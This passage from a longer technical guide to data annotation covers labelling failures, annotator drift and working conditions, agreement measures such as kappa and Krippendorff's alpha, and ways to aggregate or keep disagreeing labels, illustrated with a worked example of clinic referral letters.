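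### Failures in labelling data for driving

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) identifies 18 types of labelling problem in the car industry, based on 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK. Annotators in this industry mark cars, pedestrians and other objects in camera images and sensor readings so that driver-assistance systems can learn to recognise them.

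One expert at an annotation company shortened clients' guidelines, arguing that nobody should have to read 140 pages to understand the task. Long guidelines can still miss ordinary cases. In another project, nobody could tell whether a pedestrian on a scooter was "relevant", because the rules never strictly defined the word. This is what Harvey and colleagues call ambiguity, and a pilot using data from any city centre would probably have exposed it.

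A team in Europe used a US class list that didn't include trams. Even careful annotators had no correct label for a tram, and if they had all chosen "bus", they would have agreed perfectly on a wrong label.

Annotators often didn't know what the data were for. Several told one machine learning expert that they could do the job better if they knew what the model was supposed to learn. Purpose affects many small decisions. Another expert explained that if a box is drawn too tightly around an object, a collision avoidance system underestimates the object's size. An annotator who knows the labels are for collision avoidance can choose the larger box when the edge is unclear. Requirements passed from carmaker to supplier to annotation company, and details got lost or changed at each step.

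Some teams had software label the images first and people correct the result. The people trusted the software too much and approved its mistakes. Hidden gold questions can catch this if some of them contain deliberately wrong software labels, because anyone who approves everything will then get a low score.

The 18 types come from practitioners' accounts, and the researchers didn't measure how often each problem occurred or how much it harmed a model. They also dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer, so the list leaves out less familiar ones. Four industry experts who reviewed the list found it useful, and one compared it to the lists of possible failures that engineers use in safety analysis.

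### How labels get worse during a project

An annotator who passes a qualification test may not work as carefully two months later. Abdulmumin and colleagues studied this with three students, all native speakers of Setswana, who labelled 3,565 tweets. After training on 65 tweets, the students labelled seven batches of 500.

Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the sharpest drop between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). Agreement for the whole project was 0.76, which is excellent on the usual scale, so a team that calculated it only at the end would have missed the decline.

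The researchers used the time of every label to look for causes of the fall in agreement. Tweet length made almost no difference. The annotators went from about 20 seconds a tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but most of that speed-up came before agreement fell. The tweets they disagreed on had taken no less time than the others.

Two of the three annotators showed signs of what the researchers call autopilot, giving the same label many times in a row. The average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The late runs are only slightly longer than chance would produce, since the dataset's final labels in random order would give an average run of about 1.6. The researchers suggest a warning at 1.8, which would be useless at the clinics, where 10% of letters are urgent and a perfect annotator would have an average run of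 about 5.6. A team has to work out the average run expected from its own mix of labels before it sets a warning level.

Agreement was most strongly related to timing. It was 0.98 when all three annotators labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. In the last batch the average gap was over 20 days, as the students fitted the work around the end of the semester. The researchers conclude that people agree more when they work at the same time, and recommend that annotators label each batch within about 48 hours or in shared sessions.

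Other explanations are possible, because early batches had both short gaps and fresh annotators, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Agreement of 0.98 is also surprisingly high, given that the researchers consider the boundary between negative and neutral ambiguous. The software hid the annotators' labels from one another, but three students working at the same time may have talked, which would raise agreement without improving the labels.

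Another recommendation avoids this problem. The clinics can put the same few letters from the training round into every batch. If an annotator's labels for these letters change, the annotator's judgement has drifted, and the team can discuss the rule again before the next batch.

### Recruitment, pay and turnover

All ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that choosing annotators was a major decision. They preferred experts, but cost and time usually ruled them out.

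Pay for expert labellers varies widely. In October 2026, recruiters for AI companies were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board, compiles *The AI Training Rate Card* from public adverts. On 4 December 2026 it listed rates for law, medicine and finance that differed between platforms by up to 12.5 times, with $300 an hour at one company and $24 at another. These are advertised rates for US residents, and workers may earn less once they count unpaid time. Reading all the clinics' letters once would cost roughly $8,000 at $24 an hour and $100,000 at $300. The expense is a strong argument for version 3 of the rule, under which trained clerks can label most letters and doctors read only the difficult ones.

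Low-paid workers do much of the labelling. For *Ghostcrafting AI*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months studying platform workers in Bangladesh and found exploitative wages and unreliable payment. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) traced 17 firms that operate in 43 African countries, mainly for clients in North America and Europe. The Communications Workers of America, a union that campaigns for these workers, reports low wages, unpaid training time, unclear evaluation and inadequate training in the US (*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*). It concludes that conditions there resemble those in poorer countries.

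Work can also stop without warning. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), follows a writer who joined a project at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. Hundreds of people on the project were writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. Managers did not tell them which company the work was for or what its purpose was. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. She was next offered work rating chatbot conversations, with 45 minutes between signing the contract and the introductory meeting, on a Sunday evening.

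These accounts describe working conditions, and the link to label quality is an inference, though a reasonable one. Annotators who aren't paid to read the guideline have a reason to skim it. When annotators leave, the project loses every ruling that nobody wrote down, and their replacements have to learn the task. Workers who don't know what the model is for can't make the small decisions that the driving experts described. The clinics can avoid most of these problems by paying for training, hiring a few people for the whole project and telling them the model's purpose.

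### What researchers report about their annotators

Readers of a published dataset usually can't check whether its makers did any of this. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025. These are the shares of tasks for which the paper gave each detail:

| Detail | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
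| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| The guideline itself | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details. On a sample of 72 tasks, it matched the researchers' agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. Errors of that size could shift individual figures, especially the one for guidelines, on which the human readers also disagreed more, but they can't explain a gap between 90% and 19%. The researchers chose papers by searching for words such as "manual annotation", which probably favours authors who take annotation seriously, so reporting across the field may be worse. Some authors will have trained their annotators without mentioning it.

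Reporting improved over the period, but without a clear jump after 2022, when conferences introduced a checklist asking authors about it. Papers that used people to judge a model's output gave fewer details than papers that created a dataset, even though the judgements were often evidence for the paper's main claim.

Other people's labels are hard to reuse without the guidelines their annotators followed. If the clinics got labelled letters from another hospital without its guidelines, they couldn't tell what its annotators had counted as "urgent". Harvey and colleagues cite a review of datasets labelled for negation (words like "not" and "never") which found that a third had no guidelines. The guidelines for the rest were incomplete or inconsistent, so nobody could combine the datasets.

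## Measuring how far annotators agree

A team can test a guideline by having two annotators label the same letters separately and counting how often their labels match. The count can overstate how well the guideline works, because annotators sometimes match by luck or choose the same wrong label.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two of the clinics' annotators, A and B, label the same 1,000 letters:

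| | B: urgent | B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: urgent | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A: not urgent | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of letters with matching labels, here (60 + 860) / 1,000, or 92%.

Luck alone would produce much of that. Each annotator marks 10% of the letters urgent. If they did so without reading, both would choose "urgent" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the letters and both would choose "not urgent" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the expected agreement is 82%. *Cohen's kappa*, which dates from 1960, measures how much of the remaining 18 points the annotators achieved:

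kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often.

If half the letters were urgent and the annotators still agreed on 92%, expected agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. Kappa is higher than when 10% are urgent because chance would produce more disagreements. Annotators who labelled without reading would disagree on 180 letters when 10% are urgent and on 500 when half are. The actual annotators disagree on 80 in both cases, which is 44% of the number expected by chance in the first case and 16% in the second.

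### When one class is rare

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes a disagreement among statisticians about whether the lower figure is fair. Gwet objects that the formula for expected agreement treats every label as if the annotator had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is always hard to achieve when nearly all the cases are alike.

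The clinics' letters show that both have a point. Suppose a panel of doctors has decided that 100 of the 1,000 letters are really urgent. Each annotator finds 75 of those and wrongly marks 25 others, and the two match on 62 of the urgent letters and 858 of the rest. If they labelled other piles equally well, they would get these results:

| Share of letters really urgent | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
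|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 52% | 0.55 |
| 10% | 92% | 82% | 0.56 |
| 1% | 95% | 93% | 0.26 |

Kappa hardly changes between the first two piles, so annotators who reach 92% on a balanced pile really are better, and their kappa of 0.84 reflects that. In the last pile kappa halves although the annotators are no worse, because urgent letters are so rare there that about four in five of the annotators' "urgent" marks are mistakes. Kappa therefore describes the labels on a particular pile more than the annotators' skill.

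Raw agreement can be high just because most items fall into one category. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in 7,763 product-recommendation cases. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but about 96% of all failures were at the first stage, so the agreement expected by chance was 93.0% and kappa was only 0.29.

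Kappa can be useless when there are very few cases. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored AI models for geographic data. They matched on 13 of 14 models for one criterion and on all 14 for another, but the reported kappa was 0.00 for both. Kappa is always 0 when one rater gives every item the same score and the other does not. When both give every item that same score, the formula divides zero by zero, so the 0.00 for the second criterion isn't a measurement.

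That work also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one class dominates. On the clinics' letters AC1 is 0.90. But if B marked every letter "not urgent", AC1 would still be 0.89, while kappa would fall to 0. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) reports another correction, prevalence-adjusted kappa, beside Cohen's. With two classes, it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it adds no information to the raw figure.

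The manual for GATE, a text-analysis toolkit, recommends reporting agreement for each class alongside kappa. Agreement on "urgent" is twice the number of letters both annotators marked urgent, divided by the total number of urgent marks, which gives 120 / 200 = 60%. For "not urgent" it is 1,720 / 1,800 = 96%. The 60% is the most useful figure for the clinics, because it means that when one annotator marks a letter urgent, the other does so only three times in five. The clinics should also publish the four counts in the table so that readers can calculate everything else.

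### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa handles two annotators who have both labelled everything. *Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of annotators, with gaps, and with ordered categories. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Suppose three annotators use the classes "same day", "two weeks" and "routine":

| Letter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
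| 1 | same day | same day | same day |
| 2 | same day | two weeks | two weeks |
| 3 | two weeks | two weeks | – |
| 4 | routine | routine | routine |
| 5 | routine | routine | two weeks |
| 6 | routine | – | – |

Letter 6 drops out because its only label has nothing to match. The other five letters have 14 labels.

Observed disagreement is the average share of differing pairs per letter, weighted by each letter's number of labels. Letter 2 has three labels, and two of its three pairs differ, so it contributes 2/3 × 3 = 2. Letter 5 also contributes 2, and the others contribute 0. The total is 4, which divided by the 14 labels gives 0.286.

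Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 14 differ. There are 4 "same day", 5 "two weeks" and 5 "routine" labels, so the chance of drawing two alike is (4 × 3 + 5 × 4 + 5 × 4) / (14 × 13) = 0.286, and expected disagreement is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714. Observed disagreement is, by coincidence, also 0.286, so alpha is 1 − 0.286 / 0.714 = 0.60.

This calculation treats a disagreement between "same day" and "routine" as no worse than one between "same day" and "two weeks". To account for the order of the labels, we can weight each differing pair by the square of the number of steps between its labels, so neighbours count 1 and opposite ends count 4. Observed disagreement stays at 0.286 because every difference was one step, but expected disagreement rises to 1.374, so alpha becomes 0.79.

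The choice of distance therefore has to appear beside the result. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), one small table of labels gives an alpha of 0.743 with unordered categories, 0.815 with ranks and 0.849 with evenly spaced numbers. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that measures weighted by distance suit many labelling tasks but are harder to interpret. Such measures can also hide the disagreement that matters most. If the clinics' staff pull out "two weeks" letters and leave "routine" ones in the pile, a disagreement of one step, which a weighted measure treats as minor, decides whether a patient waits.

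With two annotators and no gaps, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa, but alpha pools both annotators' labels while kappa uses each annotator's own share of each label. If A had marked all 80 disputed letters urgent and B none of them, kappa would rise slightly, from 0.556 to 0.563, even though the annotators would then differ systematically. *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) discusses this effect and the effect of rare classes. Rare classes cause the same problem for alpha as for kappa. In *Exposía* (2026), a dataset of assessed student writing, alpha could fall below 0 despite high raw agreement when raters gave a few rare marks to different texts.

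### Boxes and text spans

Annotators who draw boxes on images almost never draw exactly the same one, so teams measure the overlap. The data vendor Claru's *Inter-Annotator Agreement* calls intersection over union the standard measure. It is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one covers. Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one shifted 10 pixels sideways, share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, which gives 0.82. The same shift on boxes of 20 × 20 gives 0.33, so a single cut-off for agreement is much stricter for small boxes, such as those around distant pedestrians, than for large ones.

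Suppose the clinics also ask annotators to highlight the phrases that make a letter urgent. Kappa suits this task badly because nobody can count the phrases that both annotators left unmarked. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to treat one annotator's phrases as the gold labels and calculate F1 for the other's. If A marks 10 phrases, B marks 8 and 6 are identical, F1 is 2 × 6 / (10 + 8) = 0.67, whichever annotator supplies the gold labels. Exact matching counts "new breast lump" and "breast lump" as a complete miss. Another measure, *gamma*, gives partial credit by aligning the two sets of phrases first, and corrects for chance.

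### Where the cut-offs came from

Many papers describe their kappa with words from a table in Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch named ranges of kappa values to describe the results of one example, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted patients' records into four categories by how certain they were of multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, which gave a kappa of 0.21. This is "fair" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, while 0.20 would be "slight".

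The other common standard comes from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as news reports. Values above 0.8 count as good, and values from 0.667 to 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* helped bring these figures into language research in the 1990s. It also repeated Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the labels will be used.

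The clinics' kappa of 0.56 is adequate for one use of the labels but not for another. Each annotator marks 100 letters urgent, so either set of labels would do for estimating how many specialist appointments the clinics need. But the annotators disagree on 80 letters, which is too many if the labels decide which patients get those appointments.

The standards also conflict. Abdulmumin and colleagues' overall kappa of 0.76 for Setswana tweets is "excellent" on the scale they used, "substantial" on Landis and Koch's, and enough only for tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. The version of kappa that Abdulmumin and colleagues used also assumes that every label is equally common, and it would give the clinics' letters 0.84 instead of 0.56.

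An agreement score between individual annotators does not apply to labels that the team has since discussed and corrected. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited how papers report annotation, they reached an alpha of only 0.585 with one another, but they settled each disagreement before using the labels.

People still aim for the thresholds. Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed felt they needed high agreement for others to accept their labels, even when they thought it a poor measure of quality. A team learns more by breaking the figure down by class, by pair of annotators and by type of letter. Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore the data in this way, because a single coefficient can hide large differences between items and between annotators.

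### How many letters to label twice

Kappa from a small sample is imprecise, and a rare class makes it worse. A common approximation for its standard error is:

standard error = √(observed × (1 − observed)) / ((1 − expected) × √n)

With 200 letters, observed agreement of 0.92 and expected agreement of 0.82, the standard error of kappa is 0.107. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.76, or from "fair" to "substantial".

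To get within 0.1 either way, the clinics need about 870 letters. A fuller formula, which allows for uncertainty in the expected agreement, gives about 750. If half the letters were urgent and the raw agreement were the same, about 110 would be enough.

*Sample Size and Decision Rules*, in the manual for the text-coding program ATLAS.ti, gives a rule of thumb that the sample should be large enough for each label to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two annotators each mark 10% of letters urgent, they would both mark the same 1% urgent by chance, so the rule requires 500 letters.

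Labelling 1,000 of the 10,000 letters twice would take the clinics about 33 extra hours. They should choose those letters at random. The 50 pilot letters are unsuitable because the team picked them to include many urgent ones.

### Agreement is not validity

Labels have *validity* if they capture the intended concept. Disagreement between annotators is evidence against validity, because if an item has one right label and two annotators label it differently, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence for validity, because annotators can make the same mistake, such as labelling every tram "bus".

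Suppose the clinics, disappointed with a kappa of 0.56, replace their rule with one that leaves no room for judgement: "Mark a letter urgent if it contains the word 'urgent'." The word appears in 100 of the 1,000 letters. The doctors also consider 100 letters urgent, but only 40 of these contain the word. Some doctors put it on every referral, and others describe an alarming finding without using it.

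| | Needs a specialist within two weeks | Contains the word "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Letters on which the annotators differ | 80 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 99.6% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Really urgent letters that each annotator marks, out of 100 | 75 | 40 |
| Letters that each annotator gets wrong | 50 | 120 |
| Letters that both get wrong | 10 | 118 |

The new rule removes nearly all the disagreements but more than doubles the errors. A team that looked only at kappa would adopt it, train a model on the labels, and probably get a high test score, since the model only has to detect one word.

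Kappa can also rise for reasons unrelated to the rule. James notes that tight deadlines may inflate agreement by encouraging superficial judgements. Software that suggests labels can have a similar effect. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labelling video, points out that higher agreement may reflect fewer arbitrary differences in where annotators mark the start of an event, or the loss of meaningful differences between annotators. The study therefore measured variation in event boundaries separately from variation in labels.

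A team needs evidence from outside the guideline to detect a shared mistake. The clinics could have doctors who haven't seen the rule judge a random sample of letters, or check what later happened to the patients. The sample should include letters that both annotators marked "not urgent", because reviewing only the disputed letters would miss all 118 shared errors.

### The same annotator, some weeks later

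*Test-retest reliability* is how often an annotator gives the same example the same label on a second occasion. It helps to explain disagreement between annotators. If annotators A and B agree on 92% of letters and each repeats their own labels 99% of the time, they probably read the rule differently, and the team should discuss it with them. If each repeats only 92% of their own labels, they disagree with each other no more than with themselves, so hard letters or inattention are more likely causes.

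In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) counted 56 reports of this measure among more than 80,000 language-research papers. More than half were about machine translation, and 15 didn't give enough information to tell how long the annotators had waited before labelling the items again.

They also had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as detecting offensive language, and label them again two weeks later. The workers repeated their own labels 74.2% of the time and matched one another 66.7% of the time. If their disagreements came only from individual inconsistency, the two figures would be about equal. Differences between people therefore seem to account for only seven or eight of the 33 percentage points of disagreement. The researchers had chosen texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary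 texts.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped the two measures together would separate subjective texts, where annotators disagree with each other but each is consistent, from ambiguous ones, where annotators also contradict themselves. To check, two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their categories did not explain the agreement figures, but the two had hardly agreed on the categories, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, so the idea remains plausible but unconfirmed.

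There is no agreed waiting time before annotators relabel the same items. After only a few minutes, they may remember their answers, and Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which consistency fell as the gap grew. Relabelling also takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) adds that tiredness and carelessness can distort the result.

Even an expert who invented the categories may label the same text differently at different times. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return", then did this twice more at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where the segments began, but only between 0.17 and 0.29 for their functions. Shvets proposes using this gap to tell human labels from a language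 model's, but one annotator is weak evidence for that. The scheme also listed the functions without defining them, so a guideline with rules and worked examples might have made the labels more consistent.

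## What to do when annotators disagree

The clinics' two annotators gave different labels to 80 letters in 1,000, so they would differ on about 800 of the full 10,000. The clinics can choose one label for each of these letters in several ways, or keep both labels. The hours below are based on the assumptions that both annotators have already read every letter and that another reading takes two minutes.

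| Choice | Extra work | What the final label hides |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, with a third annotator reading every letter | 333 hours | Whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1, and whether the best annotator lost it |
| A third annotator for the disputed letters only | 27 hours | The same, plus any doubts a third reader would have had about the other 9,200 letters |
| The two annotators discuss each disputed letter for five minutes | 133 hours | Whether one persuaded the other or the other just gave way |
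| A doctor rules on each disputed letter | 27 hours at a doctor's rate | The doctor's own mistakes and preferences |
| A statistical model of the annotators | Little, but it needs about three labels per letter | Consistent minority views, which the model counts as errors |
| Keep every label | None | Nothing, but staff still have to decide what to do with the letter |

With two classes, the first two rows always give the same final label, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. Asking the third annotator only about disputed letters therefore saves 306 hours. With more classes, three annotators may choose three different labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues left such tweets out of their training and test data. Excluding hard examples makes a dataset look cleaner, but the clinics will still receive hard letters after deployment. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*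 (Plank, 2022) cites work in which training only on high-agreement examples made the model worse.

Adjudication by a doctor probably suits the clinics best, since their rule is meant to have one right reading and someone has to be accountable for it. The doctor should read each letter before seeing the two labels, and write down the reason for their decision so the team can add it to the guideline. But a doctor who reads only disputed letters won't find the hundred or so that both annotators mislabelled.

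### Weighting annotators by their error rates

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Suppose three people label the same 10,000 letters, of which 1,000 are urgent. Annotator A finds 90% of the urgent letters and correctly marks 98% of the others as not urgent. B and C each find 50% of the urgent letters and correctly mark 70% of the others. If their errors are unrelated, the majority vote finds 700 urgent letters and wrongly marks 886 others as urgent. A alone finds 900 and wrongly marks 180.

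Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, published a way to estimate each annotator's error rates without gold labels. They had patient records in mind, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer. The method has four steps:

1. Guess the true label of every letter, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each annotator marked urgent letters urgent and cleared the others. Count the share of urgent letters too.
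3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each letter is urgent, given its three votes.
4. Return to step 2 with the probabilities in place of the guesses, so that a letter at 72% counts as 0.72 of an urgent letter. Repeat until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the rates have settled at the values above, and A marks a letter urgent while B and C mark it not urgent. Step 3 multiplies the share of letters in each class by the chance of seeing these votes in that class, a formula that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out for any number of classes:

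If the letter is urgent: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0225

If it is not urgent: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0088

Probability of urgent: 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0088) = 72%

A rarely raises a false alarm, so A's "urgent" is strong evidence. B and C each miss half of the urgent letters, so their "not urgent" is weak evidence. About 313 of the 10,000 letters would get an "urgent" from A and a "not urgent" from both B and C, and 225 of them would be urgent. A majority vote would label all 225 "not urgent".

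The method can start badly when good annotators are outnumbered. In this example the majority marks 1,586 letters urgent. A marked 48% of those urgent, while B and C each marked 83%, so after the first round A looks like the worst at finding urgent letters. Later rounds correct this, because B's and C's labels each follow A's more closely than they follow each other's, but it takes many rounds for the estimates to rank A above them. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". The clinics could shorten the process by measuring each annotator on some gold letters first.

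The gain from using Dawid and Skene's method instead of majority voting depends on how much the annotators differ. In a simulation for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), each item got three labels from a pool of twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. When annotators also missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, majority voting gave the right label 79.4% of the time and Dawid and Skene's method 88.1%. In a related test without the two bad annotators, the gain was 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

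Some items are also harder to label than others. A later model called GLAD gives each annotator an ability and each item an ease, and sets the chance of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease)). An annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of ease 1, and 60% of the time on one of ease 0.2.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

Multiplying the rates in step 3 is correct only if the annotators' errors are independent, meaning that among letters with the same true label, one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely. Suppose A marks a letter urgent and five clerks with B's error rates mark it not urgent. The calculation gives a 48% chance that the letter is urgent. But if four of the clerks copied the first, there is only one independent opinion against A's, and the correct figure is 78%.

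*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three annotators in which assuming that their errors are independent produces the opposite label from the correct calculation, even though each annotator's error rates are exactly right. Two of the annotators are language models that share mistakes because they share training data and instructions. People who learned from the same misleading example, or who talk while they work, will also share mistakes.

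In practice the rates are wrong as well, because the method estimates them from how often annotators agree. If B and C misread a rule in the same way, their matching labels make them look accurate and A look inaccurate.

The method also assumes that each item has one true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to people's ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. The method treated legitimate minority opinions as signs of annotator incompetence and concentrated the probability on "unsafe", which erased the spread of opinion in the original ratings.

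### The case for keeping every label

Plank argues that much disagreement between annotators is legitimate. Two readings of an ambiguous sentence can both be right, and people differ over whether a comment is toxic. She calls this *human label variation*, because "disagreement" suggests only one side can be right, and distinguishes it from errors such as slips of attention. She cites a study of sentence pairs that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data, and a 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues that found irreconcilable disagreement in almost all the language and image tasks it covered.

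She proposes publishing each annotator's labels for at least part of a dataset. These can't be recovered from a majority label, and teams that have them can still take a majority vote. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that preserving variation in labels is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), because it represents people whose values differ. This is a claim about what AI should be for, so test scores can't prove or refute it.

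Training on majority labels may make models overconfident about items that annotators dispute. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found this in posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, but it covered only that boundary, in one dataset and with one family of models.

### Training on soft labels

If seven out of ten annotators mark a letter urgent, its soft label is 70% urgent and 30% not urgent. The model trains on these shares through a loss that adds up the usual loss for each answer, weighted by the share of annotators who chose it:

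loss = −(0.7 × ln q + 0.3 × ln(1 − q))

Here q is the model's output for "urgent". The table compares this with training on the majority label.

| Model's output for "urgent" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the output approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a letter that three in ten annotators would have cleared. The soft label avoids this because its loss is lowest at an output of 0.70.

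Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared training on soft labels with training on majority labels. Soft labels brought the models' outputs closer to the share of annotators who chose each label, by 13% on sentence pairs, 16% on texts rated for politeness and 32% on ambiguous images. (Their summary gives 32% as the average, but that is the figure for images alone.) Accuracy against the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and hardly changed on the others. They trained only a small classifier on top of an existing model, so training a whole model might give different results.

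Few projects can afford 100 labels per item. With three votes, a soft label can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If 70% of all possible annotators would mark a letter urgent, three chosen at random will still all agree 37% of the time, and the soft label will then show no disagreement.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested a way to train when each example has few votes. Instead of the vote shares (soft labels), the model trains on a single vote, redrawn at random for each example in every pass through the training data. Over many passes, the average target is the same. They used 10,000 small images with about 50 votes each, trained on 8,000 and measured the loss against all the votes on the other 2,000. With five votes per image, drawing votes gave a loss of 0.560, better than the 0.586 from soft labels. With all the votes, both methods gave about 0.51, while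 majority labels gave 0.73. The advantage with few votes rests on five runs and one dataset, but the gap between majority labels and the other two methods is large.

### Scoring a model against many opinions

Accuracy doesn't measure how closely a model's output matches the annotators' shares. On the letter with the 70/30 split, outputs of 0.70 and 0.99 both count as a correct "urgent". Researchers therefore measure the distance between the output and the shares. The soft-label loss is one such measure, but its lowest possible value depends on how divided the annotators were, and is 0.61 for this letter. Subtracting that minimum gives the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 for an output of 0.70 and 0.15 for 0.90. A simpler measure, the *Manhattan distance*, adds up the absolute differences, so an output of 0.90 gives |0.7 − 0.9| + |0.3 − 0.1| = 0.4. Researchers can also check whether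 the model's uncertainty rises and falls with the annotators' across the test set.

The Learning with Disagreements competitions, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025, invited teams to make such predictions on shared datasets. The second covered only subjective tasks, for which *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) calls training on one combined label "obviously inappropriate". In the third, 15 teams predicted either label shares or each named annotator's label (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025).

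Individual annotators' labels were hard to predict on the largest dataset, where 506 people judged whether online replies were ironic. The best system was wrong about a person's label 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that simple rule. Systems did far better on a dataset where the same four people labelled everything and explained each label in writing. The three best teams overall calculated the share of annotators choosing each label from their predictions for individuals, so modelling each person seems to help even when only the shares matter. Everyone in the test sets had also appeared in training, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict the labels of new annotators.

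### The case for one label

Soft labels make sense only if the different answers are defensible. Suppose three of ten tired annotators miss a haemoglobin of 74 on page two of a letter. The soft label is 70% urgent, but under the clinics' rule the letter is urgent, so training on 70% teaches the model to repeat the annotators' mistakes. Abdulmumin and colleagues accept that disagreement can be meaningful, yet some of the disagreement in their data seems to have come from students fitting the work around their exams. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* acknowledges that, with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could mean one person misread the post.

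Clearer instructions also remove some disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 political science papers and found that clarifying a vague guideline reduced disagreement, though some ambiguity could remain. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* ran a pilot, answered the annotators' questions and revised the rules before collecting five labels per item. Kappa in the finished datasets still ranged from 0.39, for judging whether a text raised a medical privacy problem, to 0.84, for sorting billing cases. The paper counts a model's answer as correct if at least two of the five annotators gave it, which allows for more than one right answer without requiring the model to match the exact split among annotators. All 52,500 labels cost $4,078, or about 8 cents each.

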